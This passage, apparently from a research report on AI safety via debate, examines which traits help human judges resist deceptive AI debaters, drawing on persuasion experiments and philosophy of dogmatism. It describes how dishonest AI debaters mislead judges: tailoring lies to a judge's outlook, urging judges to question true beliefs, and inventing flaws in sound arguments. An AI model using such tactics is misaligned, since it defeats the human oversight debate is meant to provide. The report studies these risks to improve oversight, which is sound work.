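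In this example, hearing more arguments helps her only if she sees through more than half of them. Enjoying argument magnifies the effect of her discernment, so it could help the same judge against a clumsy liar and hurt her against a skilled one. The numbers are invented, and Talk2AI had no deceptive condition to test the idea, so need for cognition is only a possible risk.

### The missing test of open-minded thinking

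Yeo, Sabour and Carrillo and their colleagues did not measure AOT or intellectual humility, so their results cannot show whether either trait makes people more vulnerable to deception in particular. Cognitive reflection is the nearest substitute. In the headline research by Hubeny and colleagues, cognitive reflection and AOT shared a common factor that predicted truth sensitivity, so AOT might offer some of the same protection. But AOT also includes a willingness to revise one's opinions, which a deceiver could exploit and which the trick questions in a cognitive reflection test do not measure.

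In one encouraging study cited by Carrillo and colleagues (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024), more open-minded people were better at detecting fallacies, though people in general were more accepting of poor arguments that suited their attitudes. The task was closer to judging a debate than rating headlines is, because participants had arguments to assess, but a judge can spot a fallacy and still miss an invented fact.

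Openness to an AI's arguments can also benefit people. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. To find out whether the people who benefit most from such conversations are also the easiest to mislead, researchers would need to measure participants' traits and have the AI argue for both true and false claims.

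The paid quiz already has the right structure, and adding an AOT questionnaire would take only a few minutes. With 354 people facing Claude, the quiz would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15 between AOT and how often people gave way. If high AOT scorers gained more from honest arguments, they would be more discerning if they also lost less to deceptive ones, and just more responsive if they lost more.

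## What have AI debates shown about judges' beliefs and openness?

AI debates have brought people with opposite beliefs about COVID-19 to about the same accuracy, but the researchers did not measure their open-mindedness. The closest thing to a direct test of openness used AI models instead of people. When researchers told the models to be more open-minded, the models gave up their beliefs more often, whether the opposing argument was the better or the worse one.

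### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues chose their judges by belief. For the COVID-19 part of the study, they surveyed 650 people in the United States about their politics, where the virus came from, and how well vaccines and masks work. They picked 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 took part in consultancy, and 51 later judged debates. Consultancy and debate each produced 448 usable sessions.

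The researchers looked for claims that a non-expert would find believable whether true or false, and where people's existing views might affect their first answer. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges saw only what the AIs wrote. The researchers found accurate sources easily but often had to search for misinformation, so the honest side may have had better material.

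Across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. On COVID-19, judges were right 70.1% of the time in debate. Mainstream judges did 15.2 points better in debate than in consultancy, and sceptics did 4.7 points better.

Rahman and colleagues also found that mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times the sceptics' odds in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. The approximate accuracies below are derived from these ratios and the gains.

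| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainstream | 56% | 71% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 64% | 69% | 4.7 points |

Mainstream judges gained more from debate because they did worse in consultancy, not because they did much better in debate. Both the gap between the groups in consultancy (p = 0.11) and the difference between their gains (p = 0.13) may be due to chance. The sceptics' gain is also uncertain. If we treat the sessions as independent, its margin of error is about 9 points either way, so debate may have helped sceptics a good deal or not at all.

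The comparison also favours debate because everyone who judged a debate had already practised in consultancy, and the researchers had picked the debate judges from the larger group for their thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from having better judges.

Debate also improved the judges' *calibration*, which is how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Good calibration helps a judge decide how much weight to give her own opinion when an argument contradicts it.

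### Judges who were corrected and judges who were misled

Judges' answers were right 63% of the time before the COVID-19 debates and 70% afterwards. This 7-point gain is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong, so many combinations of the two could have produced it.

| Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 19% |
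| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 70% |

An accuracy of 70% is compatible with both rows. In the top row, the judges are stubborn, and the debates correct a few of them without misleading anyone. In the bottom row, the judges change their minds readily, and the deceptive debater persuades almost a third of those who began with the right answer to switch to the wrong one.

More is known about consultancy. As mentioned earlier, advisers who argued against a judge's initial answer corrected about 75% of the judges who began wrong and misled about half of those who began right. But advisers opposed the judge's answer only about half the time. Suppose that 63% of judges began right here too, and that nobody abandoned an answer the adviser supported. Then about 25% of the judges who began right would have switched to the wrong answer, and about 38% of those who began wrong would have switched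 to the right one. Their final accuracy would have been 61%, close to the 60% implied by the figures above. On this estimate, consultancy did not make judges more accurate.

Debate must have improved at least one of these rates. If it misled 25% of the judges who began right, as consultancy did on this estimate, it must have corrected 62% of those who began wrong. If it corrected only 38% of those who began wrong, it must have misled only about 11% of those who began right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate reduced harmful changes of mind, so at least part of the improvement probably came from judges keeping right answers they would have given up in consultancy.

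If we had these two rates for each judge, we could find out whether open-minded judges are more discerning or merely more responsive. We can't work this out from group averages.

Even with a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the study would have been too small to settle this. With 51 debate judges, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .38 between AOT and accuracy, which is slightly larger than the strongest link Hubeny and colleagues found between AOT and truth sensitivity in their research on contested claims (.37). Each judge also saw only about nine debates and would have held the wrong view at the start of about three, too few to show how readily that person accepts correction.

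Deceptive AIs may appeal to open-mindedness by encouraging judges to think critically. Rahman and colleagues had two language models identify the persuasion strategies in each session. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared in about 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancy sessions. AIs arguing for the false answer encouraged critical thinking more often than honest ones. In consultancy with mainstream judges, 23% of dishonest advisers and 15% of honest ones did so, compared with 20% and 15% with sceptics. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a deceptive AI has an obvious reason to ask a judge to question her beliefs, particularly when they are true.

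### Why scepticism is not the opposite of open-mindedness

The survey covered what people believed, but not how they had come to believe it or what would change their minds. The study therefore gives no basis for treating either the sceptics or the mainstream believers as the more open-minded judges, though many sceptics would say that they are the ones who question what they hear.

In the earlier model, a judge's belief about COVID-19 is part of her starting point, L₀, and is separate from her responsiveness, λ, and her discernment. One person may reject vaccines because she read a lot and weighed it badly, and would change her mind if someone showed her the mistake, while another may reject them because she trusts a friend and hasn't thought about it since. People with mainstream beliefs vary in the same way, because a person can hold a well-supported view without having examined the support.

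A judge's group doesn't even reliably indicate what they believed about each claim at the start. Some claims, such as one about the effectiveness of cloth masks, are close to what the survey asked. Others are about whether men develop more antibodies than women, or how flying has helped bats to evolve protection from viruses. Whether someone distrusts vaccines doesn't obviously predict their opinion on the bat claim.

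The researchers also chose only people with clear, consistent views. People who were unsure or held mixed views may have been the most interesting judges for studying openness, because uncertainty can come from humility, indifference or careful thought. The study does show that debate can work for judges from opposing camps, and that a judge's camp is a poor predictor of her accuracy after hearing both sides.

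### AI judges with human opinions

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models. They gave GPT-4o a persona based on each human judge, made up of the person's beliefs about COVID-19 and demographic details such as age, education and politics. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right in debate.

| Judge | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---:|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
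| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters could see | 78.5% |

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate than people, but they did not make it better at imitating them. It agreed with the human verdict in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one.

Some agreement is inevitable when both judges are usually right. If a person is right 70% of the time and the model with a persona 78%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 61% of the time. For the less accurate model without a persona, the figure is about 58%. The persona judge agreed with people about 5 points more than we would expect from accuracy alone, and the model without a persona about 10 points more. The persona therefore seems to have made the model's mistakes less like a person's.

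*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason not to study AI judges in place of people. It compared models with human judges on more than 600 debate speeches and found that larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects but differed substantially from people in their overall pattern of judging. So an AI judge told to act like an open-minded person may not make the same mistakes as a real one.

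The persona results are also limited because GPT-4o played both the judge and the debaters, so the judge was as capable as the AIs it was supervising. Its training data probably included many of the facts about COVID-19. The personas described people's backgrounds and opinions rather than their habits of thought, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that open-mindedness helps.

Qwen's results are more informative, because it was a much smaller model than the debaters. It did 19 points better in debate than in consultancy, where it was right only about 52% of the time. A judge that believed every adviser would score 50% in consultancy, since half the advisers argue for the false answer. Near-random judging would give the same score, so we can't be sure that Qwen was credulous. If it was, hearing both sides largely corrected for it, as signal detection theory predicts.

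### Telling a model to be open-minded

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested the effect of openness directly by telling language models how open-minded to be, on a five-level scale. They also gave each model a *belief box*, a list of statements in its prompt, each with a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each model then read an argument against one of its beliefs.

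They describe the intended change with an equation:

v′ = v + λa

Here v is the strength of the belief before the argument and v′ is its strength afterwards. The argument's force, a, is positive if the argument supports the belief and negative if it opposes it. The agent's open-mindedness, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of that force takes effect. Suppose an agent holds a belief of strength 4 and hears an argument of force −3. If λ is 0.2, the strength falls to 3.4. If λ is 1, it falls to 1.

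This is nearly the same equation as for a debate judge who starts with an opinion, with belief strength in place of log-odds. Here too, a high λ makes the agent easier to move, whether by sound arguments or clever lies. Only a, the force of the argument, could differ between the two, because an agent that saw through a lie would give it less force. Telling the agent to be open-minded changes λ but doesn't necessarily change a.

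The researchers asked the models to estimate how strong the belief would be after the debate, based on their reading of the arguments, rather than computing the equation for each agent. The experiment therefore measures how a model acts when its instructions describe a certain degree of openness, and the model might only be role-playing.

### Changing in both directions

Bilgin and colleagues used 46 cases about professional ethics to test whether the instruction worked. In one, the question is whether an insurance professional's sale of a policy is misconduct in bad faith, and the winning argument in the dataset is that selling policies is the job. They turned the winning argument in each case into an "aligned" belief and the losing argument into a "misaligned" one.

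Some agents started with the misaligned belief and read the winning argument, while others started with the aligned belief and read the losing one. In both groups, agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their minds more often, so the instruction made them easier both to correct and to mislead.

Bilgin and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that a model told to be open-minded will change its beliefs more. It is much less encouraging as evidence about good judgment. In a philosophical account they discuss, an open-minded agent revises its beliefs in response to well-grounded evidence, but their test counts any change of belief, including one in response to the argument that lost.

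Openness can help or hurt accuracy depending on how many agents start with the better belief. As an invented example, suppose a closed-minded prompt leads 10% of agents with the worse belief and 5% of those with the better one to switch, while an open-minded prompt leads 40% and 20% to switch. If half the agents start with the better belief, about 53% end with it under the closed-minded prompt and 60% under the open-minded one. If 80% start with it, the figures are 78% and 72%. Openness hurts the second group because, although agents with the worse belief are twice as likely to switch, four times as many agents start with the better one.

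GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its beliefs, especially at the two lowest levels of open-mindedness. At the two highest levels, Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often than Llama 3.3. An instruction to be "very open-minded" evidently affects some models more than others, so a prompt that suits one AI judge may make another too easy to persuade.

The researchers also gave the models a Big Five personality questionnaire, which includes a score for open-mindedness, roughly the trait that other questionnaires call Openness. Two of the models scored highest when told to be at level 3 or 4, not level 5. From the scores, the researchers expected Llama 3.3 to change its mind more than Phi-4 did at the higher levels, but Phi-4 changed more. Bilgin and colleagues do not claim that the questionnaire is valid for language models, and here its open-mindedness scores did not reliably predict how readily a model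 changed its mind.

In further tests, some using multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, a group of agents argued against a single agent. The outnumbered agent was more likely to change its belief, and the size of the effect depended on the size of the group. A larger group might supply more arguments or just repeat the same one. A debate with one AI on each side avoids this pressure from a majority, although a deceptive debater could try to recreate it by claiming that most experts agree.

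All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones, and Phi-4 has only 14 billion parameters. A stronger model might be better at noticing when an argument deserves less weight, but that would have to come from its ability to evaluate arguments, not from an instruction to be persuaded by them.

### What a good critic adds

*When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on coding, logic and maths in which one AI proposed an answer and another criticised it. With a critic, the AI judge endorsed far fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as without one. The open-mindedness instruction lacks this one-sided effect.

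The judge accepted fewer wrong answers (a lower false-alarm rate) but no fewer right ones (her hit rate). Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Her truth sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is 1.10. If a critic lowers her false-alarm rate to 25% without changing her hit rate, d′ rises to 1.52, so she has become more discerning, not just more reluctant to accept answers.

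For one Gemini model, accuracy on the logic puzzles was 10.8 percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 17.5). The post's comparison also holds when the researchers use *Youden's J*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A judge who guesses scores zero on this measure, however often she says yes. Debate raised the score significantly in all five pairings that had responded to debate.

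The critic helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an inconsistency in a puzzle grid or a difficult test that a piece of code would fail. Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge could verify the criticism rather than just summarise each side. The weakest pairings of debater and judge did not benefit.

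Openness becomes useful when a judge can test what she hears. A judge who only summarises the arguments can be willing to listen to the critic and still have no better reason to believe the critic than the proposer. Judges often can't run such a test on contested questions about vaccines or politics, so openness may help less there than it does in coding.

### Debaters that adapt to the judge

So far we have treated the arguments as fixed and asked how the judge responds. But debaters can also adapt their arguments to the judge, and knowing the judge's opinions helps them do this.

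*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes an experiment on subjective questions, which have no agreed right answer. The researchers measured which position each language model favoured, then gave it a description of a judge who held the opposite view. When the models could choose which side to defend, they tended to choose the judge's side rather than their own.

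In the original debate game, Irving and colleagues hoped that two agents free to choose their answers would both choose the truth. If the agents can tell what the judge believes, they may both choose the answer she already believes instead, and she will hear her own opinion from two apparently independent sources. An open mind won't help her much, because nobody presents the opposing case.

In the debates with persona judges, the debaters were assigned sides in advance, so they could not pick a side to suit the judge. Letting them see the judge's persona changed accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.5%. The honest and dishonest debaters could both adapt to the judge, so any advantage may have cancelled out. More capable dishonest debaters might still gain an advantage if lies are easier to tailor than the truth, since a liar can choose whichever false story fits the judge's outlook, while an honest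 debater has to work with the facts.

The experiment on subjective questions also gives some support to the idea that lying is hard, because models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already favoured. Bilgin and colleagues found the same with belief boxes. An agent was more persuasive when its box contained the claim it was arguing for, and less so when it contained the opposite. If an AI argues less persuasively against what it knows to be true, the honest side will tend to have the advantage that debate needs it to have.

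That advantage may depend on how the judge compares the arguments. In the same experiment, raters who compared arguments in pairs gave higher quality ratings to those that went against a model's own views. So the more persuasive argument was not necessarily the one that seemed better made. A reflective judge who tries to ignore how persuaded she feels and grade the arguments on quality might therefore reduce the honest debater's advantage. This is only a possibility, because the questions had no right answers and the experiment did not compare reflective judges with others.

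The order of speaking also mattered. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. The researchers ran other debates in which both sides submitted their arguments simultaneously, so neither had the last word. If a judge gives extra weight to whatever she has just heard, using this format may be easier than changing how she judges.

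## May a judge stay unmoved by an argument they cannot answer?

A debate judge will eventually hear an argument for a conclusion she finds incredible and be unable to find a flaw in it. Suppose she is confident that COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility, and the deceptive debater presents a twelve-step statistical proof that they do. She goes through it twice and accepts every step, but still finds the conclusion incredible. Experiments on persuasion can measure how far such an argument moves people, but not how far it should. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1970s. Their works discussed here are not about AI debate, so the advice to this judge is inferred from their views.

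### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the problem in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. For the vaccine judge, the reasoning goes like this:

1. She knows that the vaccines do not cause infertility.
2. If they do not, any evidence that they do is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
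4. Above all, she wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

These steps follow Kripke's own, which *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes. Each looks reasonable, yet together they allow anyone who knows something to permanently stop listening to objections. Kripke did not think this was a rational attitude to what we know, though he later added that it sometimes is.

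The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* uses an example to show how far Kripke's reasoning can go. A man knows that his car is in the car park. Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing a car just like it towed away. By Kripke's reasoning, the man should dismiss the report as misleading, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the fact that he can't see his car when he goes to fetch it.

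Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug spoke, the man knew that any such report would be misleading. After hearing it, he may no longer know where his car is. If so, he also no longer knows that the report is misleading, so he can't ignore it on that ground. Most philosophers who work on the paradox accepted this reply. It means our judge can't reject the proof just by pointing to what she knew before the debate, because she has to ask whether she still knows it.

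But Kripke was talking about a resolution made in advance. If the judge skips the deceptive debater's turns, she never gets the evidence that would destroy her knowledge. Bob Beddor argued in 2019 that planning to avoid evidence in this way is irrational. He built on a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that gathering evidence is worthwhile on average if it takes almost no time or effort. However, Good's result applies to someone who draws the right conclusions from what she learns, and a deceptive debater tries to prevent that.

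Harman's reply also doesn't cover weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair knows that a run of heads is misleading evidence of bias. A short run is too weak to destroy that knowledge, but ignoring it would still be dogmatic. A debate judge could make this mistake repeatedly. Suppose she gives the infertility claim a 1% chance and hears ten independent arguments, each of which should raise the odds by half. Together they should raise her estimate to about 37%, but if she dismisses each one as too weak to matter, she will stay at 1%. If the debater picked the ten from hundreds of possible arguments, however, the judge should give them much less weight.

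Rachel Fraser (2022) warns that ignoring contrary evidence can also make a person more confident than before. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets, they discounted some readings that fell too far from the plausible range. The remaining readings gave Millikan a more precise result and helped him win a Nobel Prize. Fraser considers this viciously circular, though a defender could say that strong evidence rightly exposes weak evidence as misleading. Our judge would be reasoning in a circle if she rejected the proof because its conclusion was false, concluded from this that the debater was a liar, and then rejected the debater's next argument because it came from a liar.

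Other philosophers reject a step in the paradox. Simpson, in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that knowing a claim puts us in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, denies that we may ignore evidence even when we do know that it is misleading. On either view, the judge needs a better reason to set the proof aside than knowing that its conclusion is false.

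### Knowing that an argument is misleading without finding the flaw

Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatic conclusion that most philosophers try to avoid. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl, 2024) sums up the argument of his 2018 book in three steps.

Fantl first claims that a person can know something controversial while facing an argument against it that she cannot fault. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are an example. Each step can seem compelling, and many people cannot say what is wrong with them, but they still know that things move. Next, he claims that people should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. Finally, he claims that if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion. It follows that a person who knows that an argument is misleading should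 disregard it.

Fantl agrees that evidence can destroy knowledge. If many historians testified that Washington was not the first US president, someone who heard them would stop knowing that he was. But Fantl denies that an apparently flawless argument always does so. If the vaccine judge still knows that the vaccines don't cause infertility, Fantl would tell her not to become less confident, even though she can't find the mistake.

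Fantl argues that staying unmoved is easier for an amateur than for an expert. Someone with little training in statistics should expect to meet misleading statistical arguments that she can't fault, so meeting one is only weak evidence for its conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge gives the infertility claim a 1% chance, and that the proof is sound if the claim is true and flawed if it is false. If she is an amateur who would miss the flaw in 90% of misleading proofs this technical, failing to find one should raise the chance only to 1.1%. If she is an expert who would miss the flaw in 5% of them, it should raise the chance to 17%. In this example even the amateur should become slightly more confident in the claim, whereas Fantl thinks her confidence should not change at all.

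A philosopher reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if the judge can't spot the flaws in arguments against her view, she may also be unable to spot flaws in the arguments that led her to it. Fantl answers that she may understand one kind of evidence better than the other. The reviewer replies that she should suspend judgment unless she has some reason to think the evidence she understands is representative of the rest. The reviewer thinks an amateur's real protection is knowing that most experts have seen such arguments and remain unconvinced.

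The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet an argument that neither can fault. The expert is more surprised and gives up her belief. The reviewer thinks it would be absurd for the novice to see this and keep believing. Fantl largely concedes the point in his reply to a similar objection from Nathan Ballantyne. He accepts that an amateur who learns that an expert could not find the flaw has more evidence than the argument alone provides, and may lose her knowledge as a result.

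The vaccine judge can rely on expert opinion, but debate is meant to help with questions that human experts may be unable to settle. The judge will seldom know the answers to those questions beforehand, so Fantl's argument will seldom justify ignoring an argument.

### When every argument sounds right

Scott Alexander defends a similar policy, but his does not require the judge to know that she is right. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 blog post he reposted in 2019, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books that scholars reject. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him. So did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

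Alexander escaped by reading other writers with eccentric theories. Each seemed to have practically proved their case, but the theories contradicted one another, so some had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody now offers him a brilliant argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this *epistemic learned helplessness*.

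He gives a reason from probability theory. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a person as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and she should keep her original opinion. In the vaccine example, a judge who would miss the flaw in every misleading proof should leave the chance at exactly 1% when she fails to find one.

Alexander would therefore tell the judge to admit that she can't answer the proof but to keep her opinion, provided that she is this bad at judging statistical arguments. She could test this by having an AI argue to her for several incompatible answers to the same question. If each case convinced her, she would know not to trust her sense of being convinced. Her ability to judge these arguments would be easier to test than whether she knows that her opinion is true.

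Alexander recognises that the policy has a drawback. He applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people never learn it. He thinks these people are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A debate judge who followed the policy on every question would give the verdict she would have given without a debate, even when that verdict was wrong.

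Alexander's experience with Velikovsky should also worry supporters of debate. He read both sides' replies to each other and changed his mind with every one. Irving and colleagues count it as a failure of debate if the judge keeps switching until the end. Alexander settled the matter using evidence about his own judgment, which more rebuttals would not have given him.

### When the surroundings are hostile

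In *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, Heather Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. It is normally a vice, but she argues that it becomes a virtue in an "epistemically hostile" environment. Her examples include Orwell's *1984*, in which the Ministry of Truth lies deliberately, and the film *Idiocracy*, in which the hostility comes from neglect. The same environment can be hostile for some people and not for others.

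An AI debate is only partly hostile, because one debater is trying to expose the other's deception, and nobody does that in *1984*. Battaly's argument therefore applies more naturally to consultancy with an adviser who usually lies, where the judge may do well not to engage seriously with anything she hears.

In a debate, the judge would have to know which debater to ignore. She can't dismiss the infertility claim as irrelevant, because it is one of the two answers she must choose between. Ignoring the debater whose conclusion she finds incredible works only if her own opinion is right, and ignoring both leaves her with the opinion she started with.

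### Taking an argument seriously without accepting it

Jason Baehr defines an open-minded person as someone who is willing and, within limits, able to step outside her usual standpoint and take the merits of a different one seriously, as Philosophy News quotes him in *What is Open-mindedness*. She can do this and still decide that the other standpoint is wrong, so his definition doesn't require the readiness to give way that open-mindedness has meant so far in this report.

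For the vaccine judge, this means asking what else would be true if the proof were correct. If the vaccines caused infertility, fewer vaccinated women who were trying to conceive should be getting pregnant, and she can ask both debaters for evidence about that. If pregnancies did not fall, taking the proof seriously has given her a good reason to reject its conclusion, even if she doesn't know which of the twelve steps is wrong.

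Fantl thinks open-mindedness requires more. On his definition, a person is open-minded about an argument only if she is willing to let it persuade her significantly if she spends time on it, finds its steps compelling and can't find a flaw. A scholar might devote his life to Zeno's arguments with no intention of ever doubting that things move. Fantl says it would be absurd for this scholar to call himself open-minded about them. Battaly is inclined to agree that engaging with a view while being unwilling to revise one's own is closer to charity or civility than to open-mindedness.

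Part of this disagreement is about what "open-minded" means. A judge who studies the proof carefully and rejects it may be open-minded by Baehr's definition and closed-minded by Fantl's. For debate, what matters is whether she decided the outcome beforehand. *Being Open-minded about Open-mindedness* offers a comparison with an idealised judge who approaches a new case by hearing all sides without prejudging them and following the claims where they lead. Such a judge can remain unconvinced, as long as she didn't resolve to do so at the start.

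Fantl also worries about people who hide such a resolution. Suppose someone argues with a friend about a conspiracy theory, knowing that nothing the friend says will change his mind. If he admits this, the friend will probably stop listening, but if he pretends to be open to persuasion, he is being manipulative. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful without deceiving anyone in a way that matters. Fantl accepts that this is possible but thinks it takes unusual charisma.

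A debate judge doesn't need to win over the debaters, so she doesn't face quite the same choice. But other people rely on her verdict and assume the debate influenced it. If she had privately decided to ignore one side, they would be trusting her prior opinion without knowing it.

### Protecting false beliefs too

Suppose another judge is sure the vaccines do cause infertility. The honest debater shows her good evidence that they don't, and she can't fault it. She believes she knows the truth, so she concludes the evidence must be misleading and ignores it. Her reasoning feels the same to her as it would if she were right.

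Fantl answers that his principle applies only to people who actually know. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill somebody by relying on it. Similarly, a person who wrongly thinks she knows something will misuse a sound principle. Fantl acknowledges that his book is not a complete guide, because he explains very little about how to tell when one knows.

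This defends the principle as a truth about knowledge, but a judge needs a rule that she can follow. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* distinguishes what a person should objectively do from what she has reason to do. If a gravely ill woman has a cup in front of her that, unknown to her, contains a cure, she should objectively drink it, but nothing she knows gives her a reason to. The judge who happens to be right about vaccines may be in a similar position. Perhaps she should objectively ignore the proof, but she can't tell whether she is that judge or the one who is wrong.

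Fantl's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Sensible people open a gun and look every time, even when they feel sure it is empty, because checking is easy and a mistake could be fatal. A judge's equivalent is to hear the argument she is tempted to ignore. In the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, 37% of judges' first answers were wrong, so a rule that let judges dismiss whatever contradicted them would have protected many errors from correction.

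The Notre Dame reviewer accuses Fantl of "ostrich epistemology". If a viewer knows that the historians are wrong about Washington, but hearing them would destroy her knowledge, she should apparently change the channel before they speak. Fantl's principle may not strictly require this, but it gives her no reason to keep watching. Baumann disagrees in *Knowledge and Dogmatism*, holding that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore contrary evidence.

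One rule may not suit everybody. *When should one be open-minded?* gives a mathematical model of people who can consider only a limited number of arguments and who differ in how well they assess a claim's source and its content. This fits the vaccine example, where the same proof should barely move an amateur but worry an expert.

### When an opponent is looking for the flaw

Unlike Fantl's amateur, who has to find the flaw alone, a debate judge has the help of an opposing debater that was rewarded in training for finding flaws. If the honest debater shows that step seven of the vaccine proof mixes up two groups of women, and the judge can see that it does, she no longer has to decide whether she may ignore an argument she can't answer.

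If the opponent finds no flaw, its failure is evidence too. The amateur gave the infertility claim a 1.1% chance after finding no flaw in the proof herself. If the opponent would expose 80% of the flaws she misses and would never make a sound step look wrong, its failure to answer the proof should raise that chance to about 5%. If it would expose 99% of them, the chance should rise to 53%. Even a judge who finds a conclusion incredible should become much less sure that it is false when a really good critic cannot answer the argument for it.

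That conclusion depends on the opponent never inventing flaws. But if the infertility claim were true, the honest debater would be the one giving the proof, and the dishonest opponent would have every reason to attack sound steps. Suppose a dishonest opponent can make a sound proof look flawed half the time, while an honest one exposes 80% of real flaws. A convincing objection should then lower the chance that the claim is true only from 1.1% to 0.7%, and the absence of one should raise it only to 2.7%. The judge learns much less either way because she can't tell a real flaw from an invented one.

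The opponent makes the most difference when the judge can check its objections. She can make them easier to check by asking it to name the first step it rejects. If the opponent picks step seven, she has one step to examine instead of twelve, and both debaters can tell her how to test it. If it keeps changing its answer, or attacks only the conclusion, she should take the proof more seriously than she did when reading it alone.

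## Which traits should a debate judge have, and can they be taught?

Anyone who runs debates can choose the judges and train them beforehand. Based on current evidence, the best way to choose judges is probably to score candidates on practice debates with known answers. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is easier to measure but is a rougher guide, and teaching it has shown some short-term benefits.

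*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, made the choice of judges a research question. They suspect that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. If the judge is strong, debaters are rewarded for exposing mistakes, but if she is weak, they are rewarded for playing to her biases. A biased judge can still be strong if she adjusts when a debater reveals the bias. If she doesn't, the debaters learn to exploit her. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as forecasting researchers found "superforecasters".

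### What forecasting research suggests

Forecasters are easier to grade than most judges because their predictions can eventually be checked against events. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed ahead for years, which luck would not explain. According to Irving and Askell, their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with careful practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, who still benefited one to two years later.

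Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) seems to be a useful habit. In three studies published in 2013, Haran, Ritov and Mellers asked people to estimate uncertain quantities. The studies varied how much control people had over the amount of information they gathered first. AOT predicted accuracy, while need for cognition and persistence did not. People who scored high on AOT did better because they gathered more information.

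A debate judge can do less of this, since the debaters choose most of what she sees, but she may be able to ask questions. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. In the first, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the second, they let a judge ask questions during the debate. AOT may help most in formats like that one, where a judge who notices a gap can ask about it.

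### Five kinds of judge

The table compares five candidates. The evidence comes mostly from research on headlines and persuasion, not from debates.

| Kind of judge | Error it should reduce | Error it risks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AOT | Accepting false claims that look doubtful on a second look | Giving a liar's invented evidence a fair hearing | Better at telling true headlines from false ones |
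| High cognitive reflection | Going with a tempting first impression | Trusting a well-reasoned case built on false facts | Better with headlines; harder to move with personal attacks and distortions |
| Sceptical of everyone | Believing a lone dishonest adviser | Rejecting true answers and good corrections | Students who distrusted science were worse at spotting false headlines |
| Knows the subject and rarely moves | Giving up a right answer | Keeping a wrong one | People who knew a topic moved less when an AI invented facts about it |
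| Mixed panel | Mistakes that only one kind of judge makes | Mistakes that all the judges share | Discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges |

General scepticism is the weakest candidate. It helps against a lying adviser in consultancy, but it cancels out when a judge compares two sides.

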